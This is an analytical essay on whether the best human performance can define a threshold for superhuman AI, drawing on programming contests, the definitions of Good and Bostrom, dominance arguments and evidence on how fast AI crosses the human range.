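# Whether the Best Human Performance Can Serve as a Threshold for Superhuman AI

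## What "better than the best humans" can mean

Superhuman artificial intelligence is AI that performs a task better than any person can. Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers often compare AI with people to mark the level at which a system would become exceptionally useful or dangerous, and a common standard is some version of "better than the best humans". That phrase can describe very different systems. It applies to the chess programs that surpassed the best players in the 1990s but could do nothing else, and it would also apply to a machine that outdid the best people at all mental work.

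A July 2026 contest gives a fairly clean example. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, brings a dozen of the world's strongest competitive programmers to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. In 2026, OpenAI entered an AI system in an exhibition match against them. In the algorithm division, contestants write efficient, exact solutions to hard mathematical problems. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. The day before, OpenAI had also won the heuristic division, in which programmers spend two days improving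 their answer to one open-ended problem.

This result could be summed up as "AI is now better than the best human programmers", which can be read in three ways. The narrowest is that the system outscored each of twelve contestants on a set of five problems. A wider reading is that it is better than every living programmer, including strong ones who did not qualify or did not enter. The widest is that it is better at programming as a whole, much of which is work that no contest sets, such as repairing old code or finding out what a customer wants.

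"Better than the best humans" could also refer to groups. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) make that division an individual competition, so the AI did not compete against a team there. In the algorithm division, two of the five problems were solved by none of the twelve finalists, so their pooled solutions would have covered at most three. These scores only partly show how a team would have done, because finalists working together from the start might have solved problems that none of them solved alone.

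The threshold also depends on the conditions of the contest. Przemysław Dębiak, who won the heuristic division in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's 2026 score in that division, though he stressed how uncertain the guess was. The best that humans can do in two days may be quite different from the best they can do in a week. Even with equal hours, the humans and the AI did not have equal resources. The system in the algorithm division had no internet access, but software around the model scaled up its computing during the contest.

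The human peak is the best performance any human achieves at a stated task, under stated conditions and at a stated date. An AI is superhuman at a task if its performance exceeds the human peak at that task.

### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good used a much broader standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good inferred that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage at the start of his own analysis, *The Singularity* (2010), because of this inference.

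Taken literally, Good's definition sets a very high bar. "Any man" includes champions, so a machine that fell short of one specialist in one specialty would not meet it. But Good doesn't specify how much better "far" means or list the intellectual activities. He also compares the machine with one man at a time, so it is unclear whether the machine must surpass a laboratory or a firm.

The machine's side of the comparison has a similar gap. Good (1962) remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or several. Anyone comparing a thousand linked copies of a model with one person therefore has to decide first whether the copies count as one machine.

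The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its lasting name, "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills and wisdom count as well as creative work in science. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do far worse than a single brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

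Bostrom had changed his definition by 2014, when his book *Superintelligence* described superintelligences as those that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) quotes this definition in a lecture and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition has to include "many" domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

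The 1998 wording covers "practically every field" and the 2014 wording covers "many very general" domains, so a system with a few large gaps might count as superintelligent under the second but not the first. The 2014 wording is also vague in other ways. To a reader in 2026, "current" could mean the people of 2014 or the people of today. "Greatly" has no number attached. "Minds" is plural, but it is unclear whether the same group of outstanding people sets the standard in every domain or each domain has its own group.

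The book also allows for more than one way of being better, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises three. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. The guide compares these to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A claim that an AI is "better" than the best humans could mean any of the three.

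AI Futures Project's more recent *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, describes superintelligence more briefly as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Authors differ on the details but share this core idea. The definition does not specify who "the best humans" are.

### Four readings

The phrase can stand for four different opponents.

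| Reading | Whom the AI must beat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single task | The best person at one stated task | An AI outscores every finalist in a programming contest. |
| Outstanding individual | One exceptional person, at everything | An AI outdoes the mathematician John von Neumann at every kind of mental work. |
| Field by field | Each field's best person, in that field | An AI beats the chess champion at chess, the best diagnostician at diagnosis, and so on through every field. |
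| Organised group | A team of experts who divide up the work | An AI designs a better spacecraft than a space agency's whole engineering staff. |

An AI could outdo von Neumann at everything and still lose to a chess champion, since von Neumann was not one. The field-by-field reading sets a higher standard, because an AI that beats the best person in every field also beats every individual at everything. Good's phrase "any man however clever", read strictly, sets the same standard.

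Groups are harder to rank as a standard of comparison. A large team can build things that no member could build alone, so on most big projects the team is harder to outperform than any one person. But Bostrom's remark about conversation suggests that a group does worse than one person at some tasks, and at those tasks outperforming the group would not guarantee outperforming its members.

No human meets the field-by-field standard. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI with broad human-like ability. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing at top expert level or above in essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that only a large group of top experts, combined, would have such intelligence. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Two people can therefore agree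 that superintelligence is ten years away when one means a system that outperforms Bostrom's best minds and the other means one that outperforms all the experts together. Definitions of AGI also vary. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests AI models, lists definitions that range from a five-level scale with "superhuman" at the top to $100 billion in profits.

Company statements can also be read in more than one way. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) announced systems that can "outperform the smartest humans" at some of the most challenging intellectual competitions. Because the sentence specifies competitions, it makes a claim about a single task or a handful of tasks. If it is quoted without them, it becomes a claim about outstanding individuals, which no set of contest results could support. The winner of a competition is also only its best contestant,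 who may not be one of the smartest humans.

*Superintelligent*, a 2016 wiki entry by Yudkowsky, distinguishes grades of performance within a single domain. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats all humans by a significant margin. An optimal system performs as well as possible, though even a careful child can draw against an optimal player of noughts and crosses. A single win in a final cannot show whether a system is weakly or strongly superhuman.

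If the best humans already get full marks on a test, a model cannot outscore them, however much stronger it may be. For example, Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had answered every question correctly at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which would only equal the best human result.

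### Coherent and usable

Each of these readings can be judged on whether it is coherent and whether it is usable. The phrase is coherent if it picks out a definite condition that a system either meets or fails to meet. It is usable if someone could tell in time that a system had met the condition. "The heaviest fish now alive in the Atlantic" is coherent, barring ties, but unusable because nobody could find the fish. A phrase can also be usable without having a definite meaning. Understanding AI reports that AtCoder's organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. The procedure for declaring a winner worked well, but it did not settle what "humanity surrenders" meant.

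Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He writes that these notions don't even make sense unless there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems, which he assumes for the sake of argument. The single-task reading requires only a way to compare performances at the task. The field-by-field reading requires such a comparison in every field, plus a decision about what counts as a field.

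A definition most needs to be usable when it sets a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government must act. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review of key terms, argues that debates over such wording matter because definitions can affect policy agendas and how enforceable laws are.

Detecting the crossing in time is the difficult part. In 2025 OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter AtCoder's algorithm division, and in 2026 its system won. The Decoder reports that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 contest that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. The system therefore probably passed the best humans during those six months. A regulator who relied on the annual final could have found out months late.

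A good threshold should meet four criteria. It should be definite, so that two people who know all the facts about a system agree on whether it has crossed the threshold. It should be measurable by a procedure that somebody can afford to run and that gives an answer while it still matters. It should be stable over time, so that the same system is not above the threshold one year and below it the next merely because people have improved or acquired better tools. It should also be tied to what people are worried about, such as a cyberattack, a new weapon or the loss of human control over AI.

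The AtCoder final does well on the first two tests, since it has fixed rules and a scoreboard. Its stability is more doubtful, because the problems and the finalists change from year to year. It does worst on the last test. People who fear such an AI almost always fear what else a system with that much skill might do, and the score is at best indirect evidence of that.

### Measuring people and studying excellence

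A reference class is the group of people an AI is compared with, such as all adults, working professionals or world champions. A larger group is not always harder to beat. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, reports that its agent finished ahead of 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder contest. The 2026 final had only 12 human contestants, but it was an elite event.

The meaning of "top human" also depends on the group. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the highest-scoring human got 498.27. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. But the top human was only the best of the secondary-school pupils who took part, and an adult professional might have scored higher.

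A human baseline is the score that a sample of people gets on the same test an AI takes. It differs from the human peak because the sample may not include the best person in the world, and the people in it may be tired, rushed or badly paid.

Scores also come on different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so it shows that first place is above second but not by how much. An interval scale also makes distances comparable, as with temperature, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30. Chalmers's AI+ needs only a ranking, but his AI++ needs more, because it compares the distance from mouse to human with the distance from human to machine. In a programming contest, the organisers decide how many points each problem carries, so a gap of 4,000 points does not necessarily correspond to a gap of any particular size in ability.

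Two bodies of research on people bear on these questions, and both are older than the current debate about AI. Historiometry is the statistical study of eminent people using historical records. Researchers turn biographies, encyclopedias and lists of works into numbers and look for patterns across many lives. It is one of the few ways to study people who can no longer be tested, such as von Neumann. Expertise research is the psychological study of how top performers differ from others and how they became so good. Its subjects are often chess players or musicians, whom psychologists can observe at work in a laboratory.

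## The case for the best human as the threshold

The main reason to use the best human as a threshold is that it can avoid an argument about which abilities matter most. An AI that beats most adults at some tasks and loses to them at others is hard to rank, because its rank depends on how much each task counts. If an AI does at least as well as the best person at every task, it ranks at least as high as any person, however much each task counts.

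### Dominance

Decision theorists call this relation dominance. Suppose there are n tasks, and write aᵢ for the AI's score on task i and hᵢ for the human peak on the same task. The AI dominates if aᵢ ≥ hᵢ on every task and aᵢ > hᵢ on at least one. Now let anybody give each task a weight wᵢ, zero or higher, to express its importance. Since wᵢaᵢ is never smaller than wᵢhᵢ, adding up the tasks gives

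w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

for every possible set of weights. People who disagree completely about the value of chess, diagnosis and poetry still have to agree that no human total beats the AI's. This is the field-by-field reading of "the best humans", because each hᵢ may belong to a different person.

The argument requires only an ordinal scale for each task, because rescaling a task's scores without changing their order leaves aᵢ ≥ hᵢ true. Nobody has to work out how many points of diagnosis equal a point of chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether intelligences fall into a single linear order, but dominance doesn't require one. It ranks an AI that is ahead on every task and leaves mixed cases unranked.

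But the common definitions use "virtually all" or "practically every" rather than "every task". Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, also quotes "virtually all domains of interest" from Bostrom's 2014 book. One exception is enough to invalidate the proof. Suppose an AI is one point ahead of the human peak on 99 tasks and ten points behind on the hundredth. With equal weights, the AI wins easily. If the hundredth task has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the 99 leads add 1 − w to the AI's average margin and the one loss subtracts 10w, so the humans have the higher average once w exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the hundredth task is carrying out a plan for months without help, someone who fears losing control of AI might well give it more weight than that.

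"Virtually all" also requires a way to count tasks. If an AI fails 1 task in 100, splitting that task into twenty smaller ones raises its failures to 20 in 119, though the AI hasn't changed.

One solution is to state the weights explicitly. Sotala notes that Bostrom compared his own definition with one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. This ranks every pair of agents, but it requires choosing weights, which dominance avoids, and nobody can compute these particular weights exactly.

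The strict version is still a sufficient condition, because an AI that outperformed the best humans at every task would meet almost any threshold based on comparison with people. As a trigger for action, it would come very late, because a single remaining weakness would keep an AI from meeting it.

### Clear cases

Chess engines are superhuman at chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that by 2020 the best engine was rated more than 600 points above the highest rating any person had ever reached. No plausible choice of champion or era would change the result. Since chess engines clearly count as superhuman at chess and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, the term is useful even if people argue about the cases in between.

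Nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of a metre and a half is not. Philosophers call terms like "tall" vague, but they don't usually conclude that such terms are meaningless. A defender of the best-human threshold can likewise treat disputes about it as borderline cases.

Chess also had a long borderline period, from 1997 to 2006, when informed people could have disagreed about whether computers had passed the best human. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. AI Impacts points out that this did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall, and dates superhuman chess to 2006, when an engine's rating first passed the highest human rating.

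The uncertain period was much shorter in Go. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and that by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half of its games against him.

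The comparison with "tall" has a limit, though. People can agree on how to rank others by height and disagree only about where "tall" begins. With "better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", they may disagree about the ranking too, because one AI can be stronger at mathematics and another at persuasion. A more precise threshold would not resolve that disagreement without a decision about what to measure.

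Strictly, a vague phrase also fails the test of coherence, since some systems neither clearly meet nor clearly fail its condition. The usual remedy is to stipulate a boundary, as legislators do when they set adulthood at 18. The definition of the human peak likewise fixes a task, conditions and a date, which works well for a single task. For superintelligence, the clear cases are still imaginary, so chess supports the broader term only indirectly.

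### Oversight

The human peak also matters because people lose a way of checking AI when it passes them. While an AI is below the peak at a task, someone who is at least as good can do the work independently and compare the results. Once the AI is above the peak, nobody can do the work as well, and when an expert disagrees with the AI, the expert may be wrong. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) remarks that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the "village idiot". People might be just as bad at judging minds above their own.

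Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A weak chess player who could never have found a brilliant combination can still see that it ended in checkmate. Similarly, the prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together.

Mathematics gives the best example. Sotala observed that theorem provers, programs that work with formal proofs, can often identify which steps are valid but not which are worth taking. This makes them poor at discovering proofs but good at checking them, and computers have since confirmed AI proofs of open problems that no person had solved. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but that takes far less work than finding the proof.

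Most work has no such checker. A program can pass every test its buyers run and then fail in conditions nobody tested. Foreign policy advice may take a decade to prove right or wrong, and even then nobody sees how the alternative would have gone.

How well human experts perform depends on their profession. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the good performers, and clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among the bad. Feedback explains much of the difference. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was correct.

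The level at which human oversight fails varies by task, which weakens the case for putting the threshold exactly at the best human. Oversight of formal proofs can continue well above that level. Oversight of intelligence analysis is unreliable well below it, because people can't reliably tell which human analysts are good. Reviewers are also rarely the best in the world. If a company's reviewers are ordinary professionals, the company can no longer check the AI's work by redoing it once the AI passes those reviewers, which may be long before it passes the best person alive.

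The argument is strongest in fields where experts are good but work is hard to check, so the only real test is the opinion of someone better. Once an AI surpasses the best human in such a field, no person can fill that role.

### Room above the human peak

A threshold set at the best human performance would matter little if AI could barely exceed it. Sotala uses research on expertise to argue that AI could go well beyond it. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve a goal. He argues that human expertise depends on mental representations, learned patterns that experts use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next.

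In one example, a firefighting lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had recognised that the situation broke the usual pattern. When recognition isn't enough, experts mentally simulate what might have happened or what would happen next. Sotala argues that AI could improve on people at both recognition and simulation.

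Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people usually handle about three causal factors and six steps at once in a mental simulation, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Better forecasting may not require such a large increase. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, the best participants were known as superforecasters. After the first year, their average error score was 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's at 100 days. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, so a modest increase in that number might improve foresight a lot.

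He notes that an AI can learn patterns from a vast number of games in parallel, while a person studies one at a time. Human learning is also limited by things unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy the brain uses. It would be a coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at just the level those limits allow. Within the human range, greater intelligence seems to keep helping. In a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people, even those in the top 1% differed in later success. About 3% of the top quarter of that group won tenure at a leading US university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter.

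Sotala concedes that prediction has limits. Small errors in a weather model grow with time, and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Individual share prices and long-term political events are close to unpredictable, and the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance three to five years out. He therefore expects an AI's advantage to come from adapting faster than people as events unfold, as a strong player does in a game, rather than from a master plan for every contingency. In his 2016 draft, Sotala called it plausible that AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks, but in the revised paper he says only that a rapid rise can't be ruled out.

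The forecasting evidence compares people with other people, so applying it to machines is an analogy. Games give more direct evidence, but it differs from game to game. AI Impacts found that chess engines kept improving for at least 14 years after they passed the best human. Draughts has a ceiling because nothing can beat perfect play, which researchers worked out in 2007. How far AI could improve beyond the best human in broader abilities is still an open question. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers how much further progress would bring once AIs match top humans, and describes its analysis as speculative.

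Sotala's reasoning also raises a problem for the threshold. If the size of the birth canal and the body's energy budget set the human peak, that peak marks no natural boundary in what minds can do. An AI that passed it might gain no new kind of power at that moment.

### How fast AI crosses the human range

An imprecise threshold does little harm if AI moves quickly through the disputed range of ability. Suppose one regulator sets the threshold at the level of a strong professional and another at the level of the world champion. If an AI takes two months to get from the first level to the second, their disagreement can delay action by two months at most.

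Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known source for the view that the human range is narrow. He draws a long line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, with the last two almost touching. He argues that both men have the same brain parts and differ by minor "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a substantially different design. The essay is about distance between brain designs and gives no timetable, but many readers took it to mean that AI would pass quickly through the human range. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, explains that people care about the width of the range because it affects how long the world has between economically useful AI and dangerous AI.

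AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies to Yudkowsky that similar designs can perform very differently. The fastest runners, for example, cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, with nearly identical bodies. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, even if the machine was hard to design and is hard to improve. Harmful mutations could have the same effect on brains, so a small difference between two brains doesn't show that an engineer could easily turn the weaker into the stronger.

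AI Impacts also looked at how long AI had taken to cross the human range. Its estimates for chess, Go, draughts and the strategy video game StarCraft run to decades. The shortest crossing among its full case studies was in image labelling, which is covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
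| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet image labelling | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | Lower champion level | Above the best champion (2011) | 2 to 3 years |

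The early figures are rough. The starting point for chess comes from an unsourced graph, and the first Go programs rarely played in human tournaments. The ImageNet figure doesn't reach the human peak. Its lower level is the median of five people who tried the task, and its upper level is the better of two trained annotators, who got 5.1% of the images wrong. AI Impacts says nobody knows how well a talented person with serious training would do. It also warns that most of its best-documented cases are board games, and that variation among people reveals little about the pace of AI.

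How long AI takes to reach the top human level depends heavily on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post that compares the two views, notes that Go programs took twenty years to rise from below the level of children with a large handicap to the top of the world, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to defeating one of the greatest players.

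AI has also moved quickly through the top of the human range in recent contests. OpenAI's rise to first place in AtCoder's algorithm division took about a year, as did the improvement from gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to the full marks reported in 2026. But these cases show only the improvement from very good to best, in contests with clear scoring.

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that this had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models.

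The argument from speed works only for some kinds of imprecision. In a programming contest today, confusing a strong finalist with the best one might shift the date of the crossing by a year or less. In chess, confusing an average adult with a champion would have shifted it by decades, and even the gap between winning a match against the champion and overtaking the best human rating was nine years. Speed also makes the threshold harder to use, because regulators have less time to notice the crossing and respond.

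## The case that each task has its own human peak

Every date given for machines overtaking people, from draughts to image labelling, refers to a single task. Some writers think this is unavoidable because intelligence is a collection of separate abilities that no single scale can rank. In their view, "superhuman" has a meaning only when a task is named, as in "superhuman at chess".

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much weaker than people in other ways. Kelly expected AI to be similarly uneven. He predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers cannot optimise everything at once. After 200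 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

Kelly's prediction doesn't fit well with his claim that "better than the best humans" is meaningless. A machine better than the best humans in every field would make the prediction false, so the prediction has a meaning only if that description does too. His remarks about trade-offs are a reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but they don't show that the description has no meaning.

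### Good at chess by human standards

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving around and seeing. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs that are not especially hard to write play far better, and Carlsen looks strong because people in general are bad at the game. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

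Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. A universally intelligent system would act well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains come close to that. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

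Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains can compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. Even with only ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. Most of those functions have no pattern that anyone could learn.

The threshold doesn't depend on who is right. The human peak at chess is whatever the best player achieves, whether or not that is good in absolute terms. If people really are narrow, the tasks on which an AI must beat them are only a small fraction of all possible tasks, which would make the field-by-field standard easier to meet.

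The argument from limited resources is more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm beats the others on average across all possible problems. An algorithm does well by suiting the problems it faces. They infer that a specialist will outperform a generalist with the same resources, and conclude that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

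But a generalist could lose to every specialist AI and still beat every human. In chess, a general system could be rated 500 points below the best engine and still above every person. Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialists into larger systems. Good thought it was a matter of definition whether such a combination counts as one AI. If it does, combining specialists is one way to build a system that beats people at everything.

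### Strange and savant systems

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that AI's strengths and weaknesses won't follow the human pattern. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and expect AI to be "strange". A strange system may be superhuman at one task and subhuman at the next, even within a single domain. For example, a usually reliable image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A person who did that probably couldn't recognise much else, but the classifier's error may reveal only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test is poor evidence that a machine has other abilities.

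The case builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems". In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) applies the term to chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts in ways that most adults don't. She uses "strict AGI" for AI that performs like a normal human across cognitive tasks, and doubts that developers will build it, because they would have to weaken skills that are already superhuman. Anyone who waits for humanlike AI as a warning of superintelligence could therefore miss superintelligence's approach.

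This is a good objection to a single line running from subhuman to superhuman, but it does not remove the end point. Suppose AI passes the human peak at each task on some date and never falls back. These dates would be close together if abilities rose together, but they may be decades apart if AI is strange. Between the earliest date and the latest, whether AI is superhuman depends on the task. After the latest, it is superhuman at everything, even if it was never humanlike along the way. Schneider accepts this possibility, writing that a savant system could become superintelligent without passing through strict AGI.

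Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to combining abilities into one score. If one way of weighting the tasks puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, an equally plausible weighting will produce a very different number. This is a strong objection when an AI is ahead on some tasks and behind on others. But an AI that is ahead on every task scores higher however the tasks are weighted, so the objection counts mainly against definitions that require it to be ahead on only "virtually all" of them.

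Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a general superintelligence is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from AI's. They argue by analogy with animals, whose abilities fit their ways of life. The analogy is weaker for AI, because developers can make money by finding and removing a model's weaknesses, whereas a squirrel gains nothing from learning chess.

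### Scores that rise together

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which seems to support a single threshold for all tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) estimates that a single underlying factor would explain 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

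The pattern has exceptions and may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis by Krakauer in which the share explained by one factor fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, though a model that is better than another at coding may be worse at understanding images.

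All these analyses compare models with other models. Suppose each new model is better than the last at both recalling facts and counting the objects in a picture. The models would then rank in the same order on both tasks, but every one of them might be far above people at recall and far below them at counting. A common factor among AIs is therefore compatible with strange intelligence. Whether abilities go together in people is a separate question.

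### Strength and effort

Even for a single task, "superhuman" can be ambiguous. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a forum post, distinguishes the strength of a performance from the effort it takes. It illustrates effort with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles where the average paid online worker gets about 64%. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5.

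The human peak depends on stated conditions, which can include a budget. For $3,000, one could pay 600 people $5 each to try the same puzzle and then choose among their answers. That group would be much harder to beat than one online worker.

The post's example of strength is CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia. Its developers compared it with four radiologists, and it beat three of them. It is better than 99% of people, because fewer than 1% of people are radiologists. But it is unclear whether it would be superhuman if it beat every radiologist except one savant, or whether the answer would change if that savant had since died or retired.

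If one savant reads scans better than an AI, the AI is not superhuman at that task, because one person is enough to set the human peak. If the savant retires, the peak drops to the level of the second-best radiologist. An AI that outperforms that radiologist then becomes superhuman without having changed, and stops being superhuman if the savant returns to work. The definition gives a definite answer each time, but the answer isn't stable. Using the best performance ever recorded would fix this where good records exist, as they do in chess.

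Finding the savant is also difficult. If the four radiologists were a random sample, a system that beat three of them could plausibly be better than anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of the profession. A test this small provides almost no information about the very best radiologists.

### Where one task ends

Anyone who wants a separate human peak for each task has to say what counts as one task. The forum post uses persuasion to show how hard this is. An AI might be superhuman at getting people to donate $5 and subhuman at getting them to join a monastery. Its success may also depend on how firmly people hold their views and whether they know they are talking to a machine.

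Chess has a milder version of the problem. One commenter on the post notes that chess engines would need extra training to play variants with different rules, and believes that certain odd tricks reliably fool the best Go programs but would not fool people. If "intelligence" covers too many different abilities to have one human peak, the same may be true of "persuasion", and perhaps even of "Go".

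Defining the task more narrowly, for example as getting strangers to donate $5 in a ten-minute online chat, makes the human peak easier to measure. But the result is weaker evidence of the broader ability people care about.

A set of narrow tasks may also omit part of a job. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, although the number of radiologists was growing. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. This was a remark, not a study, and employment depends on many things besides ability. But if he is right, an AI could pass the human peak at every task on a list and still be worse at the job. Dominance has the same weakness, since it covers only the tasks on the list.

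### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with it could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and also learn useful tasks that no human can do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills, because nobody could finish testing the skills one at a time.

This standard is less demanding than superintelligence, because the system only has to be able to learn to beat people at whichever task it is given. It could still qualify if it forgot chess while learning diagnosis. The difference shrinks if a developer can train one copy for each task and link the copies together.

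Goldfeder and colleagues object to tying benchmarks to human performance, but their own definition depends on it, since it uses the phrase "exceed humans" without specifying which humans. If the phrase means the best humans, then checking whether an AI meets the definition requires knowing the human peak for every task people can do. The field-by-field reading requires the same knowledge.

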